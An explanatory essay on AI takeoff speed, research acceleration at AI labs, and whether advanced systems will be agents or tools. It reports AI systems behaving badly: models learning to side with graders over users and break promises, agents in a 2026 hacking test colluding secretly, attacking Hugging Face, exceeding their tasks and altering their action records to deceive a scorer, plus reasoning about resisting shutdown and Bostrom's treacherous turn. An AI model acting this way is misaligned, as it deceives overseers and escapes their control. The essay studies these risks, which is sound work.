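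The answer is sensitive to both numbers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how quickly language models become more efficient. In one, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Another puts the efficiency gain at about three times a year, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guesses four times a year. These estimates agree fairly well, but r also depends on how fast research effort grew. If efficiency triples in a year, r is about 1.6 when total research effort doubled in that year, 1 when it tripled and 0.8 when it quadrupled.

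The number of researchers is also an imperfect measure of research effort, because they had more chips to experiment with each year. If the extra chips produced much of the progress, counting only people overestimates r. In an explosion confined to software, the number of artificial researchers would grow while the number of chips stayed the same.

The growth in chips may also inflate the other number. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) discusses methods that help very little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. In his invented example, a company trains a model in 2025 with one unit of computing power, and a better one in 2026 with three units and new algorithms. The old algorithms would have needed ten units to match the 2026 model, so the company credits the new ones with a gain of 3.3 times. With only one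 unit, the new algorithms would have matched the old ones running on 2.5 units, a gain of 2.5 times. The company would not have more chips to use during a software explosion, so 2.5 is the relevant figure.

Davidson thinks the error is small in practice, because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and computing power grows less in that time than in a year. That seems right, but in his example the correction lowers r by about a quarter, enough to turn 1.2 into 0.9, so even a modest error could matter if r is close to 1.

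A direct test with small models gives a lower rate of progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on combinations of public data and public model designs from different years, using several small amounts of computing power. With the largest amount, better data made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9 times a year. With research effort doubling every year, r would be about 0.9. This is probably an underestimate, since tests on small models miss the methods that work best at large scale and companies don't publish their best methods. Still, the evidence doesn't clearly show whether r is above or below 1.

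### Chips and training time

The model also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research. People who work on a problem at the same time often duplicate one another's work, and artificial researchers would too. If doubling their number produces only 1.6 times as much research, an explosion requires r to be above about 1.5 instead of 1.

Artificial researchers would also have to share the chips for their experiments, which Eth and Davidson treat as one of two major obstacles. This obstacle could be severe. In Naam's figures for OpenAI, each doubling of AI use went with only about 7% more experiments. At that rate, if research progress depended only on the number of experiments, r would have to be above 10.

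Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms also let experiments run on less compute. If a test that needed 1,000 chips last year needs 300 this year, the same data centre can run about three times as many. This has happened repeatedly, so it is reasonable to expect it again. It helps less if researchers have to test their ideas at close to full scale. The methods Davidson discusses pay off only in large runs, which suggests that researchers often do have to.

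The other obstacle is the time it takes to train a new model, which can be months. However quickly the artificial researchers think, they can't use a better model until it has been trained. Eth and Davidson again expect progress in algorithms to help, because a more efficient training run can also be a shorter one. But if the company uses efficiency gains to shorten its runs, it has less left over for making the models more capable. If efficiency doubles, a three-month run can produce a better model in three months or an equally good one in six weeks. Eth and Davidson accept that both obstacles would slow progress, and claim only that plausible ways around them exist.

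### Ord on the time a cycle takes

In the equation dC/dt = A, every improvement takes effect as soon as a researcher finds it. Ord objects that real improvement comes in steps, because someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute.

Suppose r is 2 and a new version of the software comes into use only every quarter of a unit of time, with research continuing at the old version's pace between releases. At t = 1, where the continuous formula gives infinity, the software is about 13 times as efficient as at the start. At t = 2, it is about ten million times as efficient. The explosion is still enormous, but it comes later, and efficiency remains finite at every date.

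This is true however high r is. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. To reach infinity, the system would have to complete infinitely many cycles in a finite time, so the cycles would have to shrink towards zero fast enough to keep their total length finite. Cycles of 1 month, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on take two months in total. Cycles of 1 month, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly. The first million take a little over 14 months, and the total keeps rising without limit.

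Ord proves that the size of the gain in each cycle hardly matters to this question. Even small, diminishing gains lead to infinity if they add up without limit and the cycles shrink fast enough, but no rate of improvement is enough if the cycles shrink too slowly.

Ord identifies a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Economists' models tend to leave it out because they usually make the growth of A depend on a fixed power of A, and in such a model any growth faster than exponential eventually becomes infinite. Suppose instead that A is the number of artificial researchers and each one works slightly better when there are more colleagues to learn from, so that dA/dt = A log A. Starting from 2, A reaches about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. It grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date. Ord notes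 that Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

With continuous equations, this middle class is narrow. Once Ord accounts for the length of each cycle, it becomes the normal result whenever returns are high enough and the cycles can't shrink to nothing. In his example, a measure of intelligence grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continued for a year, the measure would rise about 310-fold, and it would keep growing faster without ever becoming infinite. Someone using the standard model would wrongly conclude that it would become infinite within a finite time.

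Ord thinks the cycles will probably stop shrinking well before they reach zero. Rewriting the software that surrounds a model can take seconds, but that affects only a small part of the system and its benefits should soon run out. Better training methods take months to pay off, and a new way of making chips can take decades. He therefore suggests that an explosion might have several phases. Progress would first be exponential at the speed of human research, then accelerate as AI shortens the cycle. When the cycle can't get any shorter, progress would become exponential again at a much higher rate, and finally level off.

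Ord's argument is a good reason to distrust forecasts that name a date for infinite growth. But it is little reassurance about the danger, because, as he points out, even a steady tenfold speed-up could be dangerous.

He also warns that A in these models measures efficiency, so an explosion in A is an explosion in the amount of AI labour. An AI could also improve its intelligence, so the models may understate what would happen. But even unlimited computing power might not make current systems good at work that can't be graded automatically. Reed has a similar worry about AI that becomes superhuman only at AI research.

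### Code, researchers and progress at Anthropic

The model depends on how much faster the software itself improves. This is harder to measure than an AI company's use of AI or its staff's output, which are the easiest things to count.

Anthropic's figures show that a large increase in code output can produce a much smaller increase in research speed. METR's *Notes* page records that Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July 2026 that this probably made individual researchers more than twice as productive. Yet Anthropic's August risk report, as described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), concluded that research as a whole was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

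An earlier Anthropic study of its own staff suggests one reason for the gap. About 27% of the work they did with the company's model, Claude, was on tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, such as making useful but inessential tools. Such work is presumably worth less than the average task. Most employees also said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work, so people may still have been a bottleneck in most of it.

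METR then tried to measure the result itself. From August to October 2026, its staff examined unpublished test results, computing budgets and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that the pace had doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

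METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which is a smaller share of total progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI accounts for 0.8 out of 2, or 40% of current progress. If the pace rose only to 1.4, the lower estimate, AI accounts for about 23%. Either share is remarkable for technology that could barely write a working program a few years earlier, but people, chips and ordinary research still account for most of the progress.

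METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI R&D from speeding up further over the next year. This counts against the view that AI research will soon stop speeding itself up. But METR also warns that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't check the most important part of the case.

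### Can AI choose better experiments?

If chips limit the number of experiments, an AI can still speed up research by choosing better experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this ability separately from programming. The AI under test decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results. A second AI, the same in every trial, wrote the code and ran the experiments on a single chip, using up to 40 hours of chip time. The eight tasks included selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts.

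Jaffe and Sherburn hired 24 human experts to do the same tasks under the same conditions, and took the best human attempt on each task as the standard. An AI that needed 20 hours of chip time to match a score the best expert reached in 40 would get a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' did. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

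This is some of the best evidence that AI can make up for a shortage of chips. An AI with a multiplier of 2 gets as much from its experiments as the expert would from chips that ran twice as fast. As an illustration, Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the AI Futures Model. Doing so raised the model's probability of a runaway driven by better research judgment alone from 51% to 88%, and moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

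Those forecasts depend on the three-month trend continuing, and another result from the same experiment is a reason to doubt that it will. The models' final scores, measured against the experts, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout the period, with no acceleration. That rate is less than a twofold increase in a year, compared with 16-fold for a doubling every three months.

Both trends can be real. Once an AI has passed the expert's best score, its multiplier depends only on how quickly it reached that score. An AI that matched the expert after 17 hours and made little progress in the other 23 would have a multiplier above 2 and an ordinary final score. The models may therefore be getting much faster at reaching results that good researchers can already reach, while their ability to go beyond those results improves much more slowly. An intelligence explosion probably needs both abilities,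 because progress at the frontier depends on improvements that nobody has found yet.

Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, and they gave the AI its problems instead of asking it to find worthwhile ones. The benchmark measures how useful AI could be to AI research, but it can't show whether AI had already caused the improvement in the models it tested.

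### OpenAI's loss data

In a November 2026 post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, measured the company's progress since GPT-3.5 by how well each model predicts text after pretraining. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of the training data. Each model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, and its loss is lower when it gives a higher probability to the correct one.

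METR found the sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to these data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year in the first period and 17% in the second.

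Unlike the amount of code a company writes, loss measures a result, and models have not already reached the best possible score on it. But "seven times faster" exaggerates how much overall AI progress sped up, because the earlier figure is so low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Anyone who used both models would say that AI had improved in that time.

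Most of the progress in those years came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practise on problems and learn from their successes. Pretraining loss doesn't capture this progress at all, as Kaplan (2026) emphasises in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability.

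Conversely, loss may also improve faster than the abilities people care about. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note of 5 December that tries to explain why OpenAI's loss breaks from its earlier trend while two broad indices of capability do not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use a long series of written steps, an ability that a test of predicting the next piece of text would not measure.

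The break may be partly a measurement error. Mowshowitz reports that Ord raised this possibility, that OpenAI used only a small amount of test text, and that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o the company changed how its models divide text into pieces. Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an illusion, and that seems reasonable. The change in how models divide text came about two years before the break, so it can't easily explain a sudden improvement in 2026.

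### A feedback loop, or money and chips?

A company can improve its models faster because AI is helping, because it has more chips, or because its researchers have found something that works. Only the first could lead to an intelligence explosion in software.

For OpenAI, the second and third explanations are strong. A LessWrong user wrote in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and then used computing power that it couldn't exploit before. This roughly matches the timing of the break in the data. It also explains why loss had improved so little beforehand, which a feedback loop does not.

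If this explanation is right, the rapid fall in loss will slow once the backlog is gone. But Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027. If AI's largest contribution to pretraining is still to come, that also suggests AI was not the main cause of the break in February 2026.

The case for a feedback loop is stronger at Anthropic. METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration they found. This finding is important, but chips could still matter in another way, because companies also use them to run their AI researchers. AI's contribution may grow because the models are better or because the company runs many more copies of them. In the growth model, only the gain from better software feeds back. Running more copies on newly bought chips speeds up research just as hiring more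 people would, and the effect lasts only as long as the company keeps buying chips.

A one-off change in method could also explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason through problems at length. Nobody attributed that change to AI doing research, because AI was not good enough at the time. Anthropic's models also began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025. If Anthropic simply adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI, that change would explain its acceleration without a feedback loop.

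Data from the research group Epoch AI are consistent with this. Three of its four measures of capability accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth did not, perhaps because companies had not trained their models for its conditions, which allow only five attempts at writing a program and no outside tools.

METR partly accepts this explanation. It thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, and it attributes most of the acceleration to AI only by October 2026. METR also had access to internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not. So AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's research noticeably by the autumn, but the twofold figure very likely includes some of the benefit of a new training method that would have arrived anyway.

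None of this gives a value for r. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But it may not compound, since AI can double the pace of research once even if r is below 1. Ord adds that even a good measurement of r over a limited period can't settle the matter, because returns may rise or fall later.

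Companies could publish data that would help answer the question. Davidson wants them to report how well their new algorithms work with the previous year's computing power, which would separate the gains from better software from the gains from more chips. Ord wants them to report how long each cycle of pretraining and reinforcement learning takes. Even without these figures, progress in 2027 could help distinguish the rival explanations. If a new training method caused the change at Anthropic, its models should keep improving at about twice the old pace. If they instead improve at three or four times the old pace, and the company has not bought a matching number of chips to train its models and run its artificial researchers, a feedback loop would be a much better explanation.

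## Will the system be an agent or a tool?

People could have a good estimate of how fast AI research can speed itself up and still not know what they will have to control at the end of it. Suppose takeoff lasts one year. If the progress comes from a single program that has its own goal and rewrites itself, as Yudkowsky imagined in 2001, its makers have to get the goal right before they start it. If the same progress comes from thousands of programs that each do a limited job and then stop, there may be no such goal, and the main danger may be what people do with the results. If it comes from a large population of AIs working together, controlling them may be more like running an organisation whose staff work too fast for anyone to supervise closely.

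### Why almost any goal could be dangerous

Good imagined a machine that protected itself from the off switch, but he never explained why it would want to stay on. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, offered an explanation that doesn't require a survival instinct. In one of his examples, a chess-playing robot aims to win as many games as possible. It can't win while it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It could also play better with more computing power, so it has a reason to get more. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have such "drives", tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. He argued that these systems would also tend to improve themselves and protect their goals from modification.

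*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) combined a similar idea with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that many different final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same intermediate goals. The five he discusses are staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. For example, a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi could calculate more of them by taking people's computers, even if it had no hostility toward people.

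Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Filing a tax return helps people with almost any aim, he pointed out, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The distinction between a drive and an instrumental reason is useful because other reasons can outweigh an instrumental one. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need more intelligence of its own, and an agent with equally powerful rivals may find that the resources it wants already belong to someone else. An agent that nobody trusted to keep its promises might even change its final goals to include keeping them, and let others verify the change.

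Orthogonality is the easier thesis to defend, because Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at reaching given ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who never cares about pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal are physically possible.

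None of this shows which goals engineers will produce. Bostrom thought it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that valued only the digits of pi than one that valued human welfare. That was a reasonable guess when people expected to write the goal by hand. It is less obviously true of models that learn from human writing, because they can discuss human values in detail, although a system can understand a value without acting on it.

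### The premise about lasting goals

Omohundro and Bostrom both assume that the system has goals about the state of the world and that these goals stay much the same over time. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation also requires a goal that extends some way into the future.

Suppose an AI delivers 100 parcels a month, and its operators plan to switch it off at the end of this month. If it resists and fails, they will switch it off immediately and it will deliver nothing. If its goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible over the next year, successful resistance would let it deliver 1,200 instead of 100, so resisting is worthwhile if its chance of success is above one in twelve. If its goal is only to deliver as many as possible this month, resisting can't increase the number it delivers and could reduce it to zero. Two equally intelligent AIs can therefore differ in whether they have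 a reason to resist, depending on how far ahead their goals extend.

A system can also act in the world without having a lasting goal. A program that books flights may click through dozens of pages without asking permission, but its goal comes from the user and ends with the booking. People call both this program and Bostrom's pi-calculating superintelligence "agents". Evidence that companies are building agents like the flight booker is therefore only weak evidence that they will end up with one like Bostrom's.

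### Four kinds of system

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorted possible systems by how they would work for their owners.

| Type | How it works | What it might do about a new disease |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | Tells researchers which drug is most likely to work |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next | Makes and distributes the drug, then stops |
| Sovereign | Pursues a broad aim indefinitely | Protects public health from then on, without further orders |
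| Tool | Performs a function without pursuing a goal | Calculates how strongly each molecule binds to a protein |

Bostrom thought that oracles, genies and sovereigns differ less than they seem. An oracle designed to give correct answers may seek more computers to work them out, and a genie may carry out a badly worded command before anyone can withdraw it. Good had hoped for oracles under international control, while Vinge doubted that people could confine a superhuman mind to giving advice. Unlike a sovereign, an oracle at least gives people time to think before they act.

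Tools avoid the problem of motives, but Bostrom warned that a powerful search can produce results that nobody intended. In one experiment he described, researchers used a program that imitated evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The winning circuit was a makeshift radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. This is a good reason to examine a tool's output before using it. But the circuit didn't stop the researchers from examining it or throwing it away, so the example doesn't show that tools and agents are equally hard to control.

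### Karnofsky's tool AI and Yudkowsky's reply

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained that the institute had neglected the distinction between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the passage, in which he wrote that Google Maps is far better than he is at planning routes but has no "utility" that it tries to maximise. It displays a route, which the driver can ignore.

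Karnofsky thought a much more capable AI could work the same way. It would interpret the user's request, predict the outcome of each possible action and find the one that best met the request. Then it would report that action and its likely consequences instead of carrying it out. Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and accepted that the institute had not clearly answered the point about tools in writing.

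In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky argued that no program can examine every possible action, so its advice will depend on how it searches as well as on what the user wants. A very good planner may also have to invent new methods. Computer scientists needed about thirty years of mathematics and programming to establish that 20 moves are always enough to solve a Rubik's Cube, and no one could have found solutions that short with ordinary human planning. A planner that did better than humanity would need to be capable of similar research, which would make it much less like Google Maps.

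Explaining the advice is also difficult. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend moving a pawn, but the full explanation was a search tree of billions of positions. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence for producing a cancer drug, people may be unable to check that it will work. The designers might program the AI to prefer plans that users can understand, but then it would be choosing its reports partly by their effect on users.

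In an example Yudkowsky adapted from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that he will certainly die soon. He despairs and ends his life, which eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the prediction correct. If the designers instead score the program's answers by how well things turn out, it may tell the patient something false because believing it will lead him to take the action it ranks highest.

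This objection doesn't quite apply to Karnofsky's sketch, in which the program ranks actions and only then describes the best one. But it anticipated a problem with modern chatbots, which have learned to flatter people because developers train them partly on whether people approve of their answers. A system that only talks can therefore learn to influence its reader without anyone asking it to. Flattery is much less serious than the disasters Yudkowsky had in mind, and he didn't claim that any particular failure was certain. He allowed that a planning oracle might be the best design, but thought that building one safely would require much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

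Yudkowsky also doubted that software naturally takes the form of advice. Computers reallocate memory without user approval, cars correct a skid by themselves, and trading programs buy and sell in microseconds. He argued that people overlook most software because it doesn't interact with them.

### Why people turn tools into agents

The independent writer Gwern Branwen extended this point in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that agents will outcompete tools because they are more useful and can become more intelligent.

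To illustrate the first reason, suppose a job takes 1,000 steps and an AI needs one second for each. An agent finishes in about 17 minutes. If a person spends one minute approving every step, the job takes about 17 hours. A company that insists on approval will struggle to compete with one that doesn't.

Owners can also have a person approve only the ten most serious steps, in which case the job takes about 27 minutes. Competition therefore puts much more pressure on people to stop checking every step than to stop checking a few important ones. However, somebody has to know in advance which steps are important.

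Gwern's second reason is that choosing actions helps a system think and learn. A system that can decide which calculation to do next, which document to read or which experiment to run will often get more out of the same resources than one that just processes what people give it. If so, even someone who only wants answers has a reason to build an agent.

Early language models seemed to support Karnofsky's view. They answered questions on almost any subject but could hardly complete a task by themselves, so general ability evidently did not require much agency. Developers then trained models to work through problems in many steps, run code and search the web, and the models became much better at both answering questions and acting. By June 2026, METR (2026) had reported that agents were completing some tasks that would take people weeks. Gwern was largely right about what companies would build.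 His argument is weaker as a prediction of lasting goals, since customers gain nothing from an agent that keeps pursuing a goal after the task is done.

### Research without a central agent

Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, accepts that people will build agents but denies that they are needed for progress. AI systems come from research and development, which is a collection of tasks that people can automate one at a time. One program might propose a design for a neural network, another might prepare the training data, and others might run tests or look for faults. Each makes AI research a little faster, and the results include better versions of the same programs. So technology improves recursively even though no program has the goal of improving itself.

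Drexler calls a full set of such programs comprehensive AI services. If a hospital needed software to interpret a new kind of scan, the services could develop it on request. That software would do only one job, but the capacity to develop software for any job would be a form of general intelligence. In a talk at EA Global (2018), Drexler said that this technology base is not itself an agent but can supply agents as products.

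In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that most writers had wrongly treated superintelligence as the mind of a rational agent. If he is right, the intelligence explosion Good described could happen without creating anything that wants to escape. People could also use very capable services to test agents before releasing them. The control problem would then be mainly about who could order which services and what happened when a customer ordered a dangerous agent.

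AI has developed only partly as Drexler described. Companies mostly sell a few general models that can each do thousands of jobs, rather than thousands of specialised products. But they often use these models as he imagined, starting many copies that each do a limited task and stop. Whether such copies count as services or agents depends less on the model's size than on whether its aims last beyond the task.

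In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose avoiding agency more deliberately, with a "Scientist AI". It would develop theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions, with an estimate of its own uncertainty. They want people to use it for scientific research, as a guardrail on other AIs, and to help build even more intelligent systems safely.

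An AI that only makes predictions could still pursue a goal, because predictions can affect events. If a trusted AI forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. An AI rewarded in training when its forecasts came true could learn to prefer forecasts that make themselves come true. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose a training objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the real world. They also suggest restricting the AI to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen to the bank if nobody saw the forecast. The AI then can't improve its accuracy by influencing people.

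This proposal is more careful than Karnofsky's because it tries to explain how agency could arise unintentionally. But it can't stop a user from adding agency afterwards. A short program could query the Scientist AI for the action that would best achieve some aim, take that action, and repeat. The resulting system would act in the world, although its aim would come from the user.

The guardrail is meant for a world where other people build agents anyway. The Scientist AI would estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause serious harm, and block the action if the chance was too high. Setting the limit is difficult when agents act often. If the limit were one in a million and a group of agents took a million actions a day, the guardrail could work perfectly and still allow an average of up to one seriously harmful action a day.

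### A population of AI researchers

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues also replace Yudkowsky's self-editing program with many systems, but in their "intelligence recursion", defined in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a population of AIs designs the next generation of AIs without human help. They think even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into one year. Managers who reviewed the work monthly would then have to understand ten months of ordinary progress at each review.

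Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no one could permanently solve the problem of controlling such a process. They compare it to steering a large institution, which can drift away from its mission even if nobody decides to change it. They think that loss of control would be "highly likely and the default" if people started a recursion at full speed with the best existing safeguards.

Unlike a single program, a population lets its managers replace individual members, have some check the work of others, and read the messages that pass between them. But checking helps only if the members don't share faults or cover for one another, and copies of one model may do both. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats how to steer such groups, and how to stop falsehoods from spreading through them, as unsolved research problems. It also leaves open whether a given amount of computing power produces more intelligence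 when it runs more copies or one larger model. If a larger model produces more, the outcome could again be the single system that Yudkowsky and Bostrom pictured.

### Models that learn to please the grader

By 2026 researchers could test what training had taught some models to pursue. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often another program, gives better results a higher reward. A model may learn to do what its developers want or what it predicts the grader will reward. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

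Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate the two. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward one style of writing a loop in code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the two copies use a given style. If the copy whose documents say graders like the style uses it 70% of the time, and the other copy uses it 30% of the time, the gap is 40 percentage points. A gap of zero would mean that the models favoured neither side.

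Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, against both users and OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the gap stayed near zero. In a test of honesty, a model had to promise its supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, but couldn't finish the task without it. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more in a late version than in an early one.

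The test seems to measure something real. When Højmark and colleagues also tried it on a different model, gpt-oss-120b, the gap was 33 points in the unmodified model and 86 in a copy that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for rewards. But the growing preference for the grader appeared in experimental versions of o3, so it doesn't show how strongly the version OpenAI released favours the grader.

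Such a model doesn't have the developers' goals, but it doesn't necessarily have the kind of goal Bostrom described either. If it cares only about its score on the current task, it is like the AI that cares only about this month's parcels and has little reason to resist a later shutdown. But it might want a good score so that developers will leave its other aims alone or give it more influence later. Højmark and colleagues say their definition doesn't distinguish these cases. The model would also behave differently whenever its beliefs about the grader changed, so its goals could seem to shift even if it had a single stable aim of pleasing whoever is judging it.

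Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns against focusing on reward alone, because training could produce several similar motives. For instance, a model might want developers to choose it for wider use, which would give it a reason to plan beyond the current test. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says current models' misbehaviour is "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly resembles an effort to perform well in training and evaluations.

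### The agents that worked together

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR, found that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

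The test's designers had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks. These agents looked for a general way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks. Some also altered parts of the record of their own actions to test a method for deceiving the scorer.

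Much of this fits the convergence thesis well. Nobody gave the agents the goal of acquiring other people's passwords or concealing what they did. Their aim was trivial, to pass a test, and doing these things helped. The incident is much better evidence for Bostrom's argument than any thought experiment about paperclips, because the agents worked out the intermediate goals themselves.

The evidence on self-preservation points the other way. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could stop them completing their own tasks, and several ended their runs early as a result. The organisers often recruited agents that had little of their budget left, and reminded some that they had already lost their chance of a pass. These agents risked little by volunteering, though they also had little to gain. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". This may partly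 imitate how people behave in teams, since models learn from human writing. Whatever the cause, agents that cared only about their own scores would have had no reason to make these sacrifices.

The agents behaved like a group rather than a single mind. They divided the work, set rules for shared equipment, sometimes quarrelled, and developed a way to sign messages because impersonation had become a problem. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The agents had found a way to produce the required answers within hours, but they believed the scorer would check how they got them. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat this check, which, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up.

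So Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison with an institution fits the incident best, though this institution formed without anyone's permission and had no human managers. The incident does not resemble one agent with a fixed goal. "Many agents with shifting goals" is not quite right either, because the methods changed from day to day while the aim of passing the test stayed much the same.

The conditions were unusual. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, many had impossible tasks, and most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on AI to read the enormous records, and did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done anything worse. We can't assume that agents doing ordinary office work would behave this way. But OpenAI has said that its agents had been using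 unauthorised message boards in training since May, so this wasn't an isolated accident.

The incident also makes short-term goals less reassuring. An agent whose goal ends with its task has little reason to protect itself, as the parcel example suggests, but a group of such agents can continue a project after its members stop. The agent that started the message board passed its research to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer went on to organise hundreds of others.

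## Will there be time to correct mistakes?

People usually make a technology safe by trial and error. For this to work with AI, faults have to appear while the systems are still too weak to do irreparable harm, and people have to fix them before much stronger systems arrive. Takeoff speed limits the number of attempts. If developers need three months to find a fault, understand it and train a corrected model, they can complete 40 attempts in a ten-year takeoff, four in a one-year takeoff and none in a one-week takeoff.

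This arithmetic depends on the faults being visible, but Bostrom argued that the most dangerous one might stay hidden until it was too late to fix.

### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, describes a hypothetical future in which driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians. Investigators blame errors of judgment by the AI. As the systems get smarter they have fewer accidents, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a system that can improve itself and test it in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. Its behavior improves as it gets smarter, so they let it out, and it turns against them.

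Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, because people would shut down or alter an AI that didn't. Once it is strong enough to succeed, it pursues its real goal without warning. The AI doesn't have to malfunction or change its goal, since the same goal leads to both kinds of behaviour. Bostrom writes that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous", so people who saw AI become safer as it got smarter were relying on a trend that was real but didn't last.

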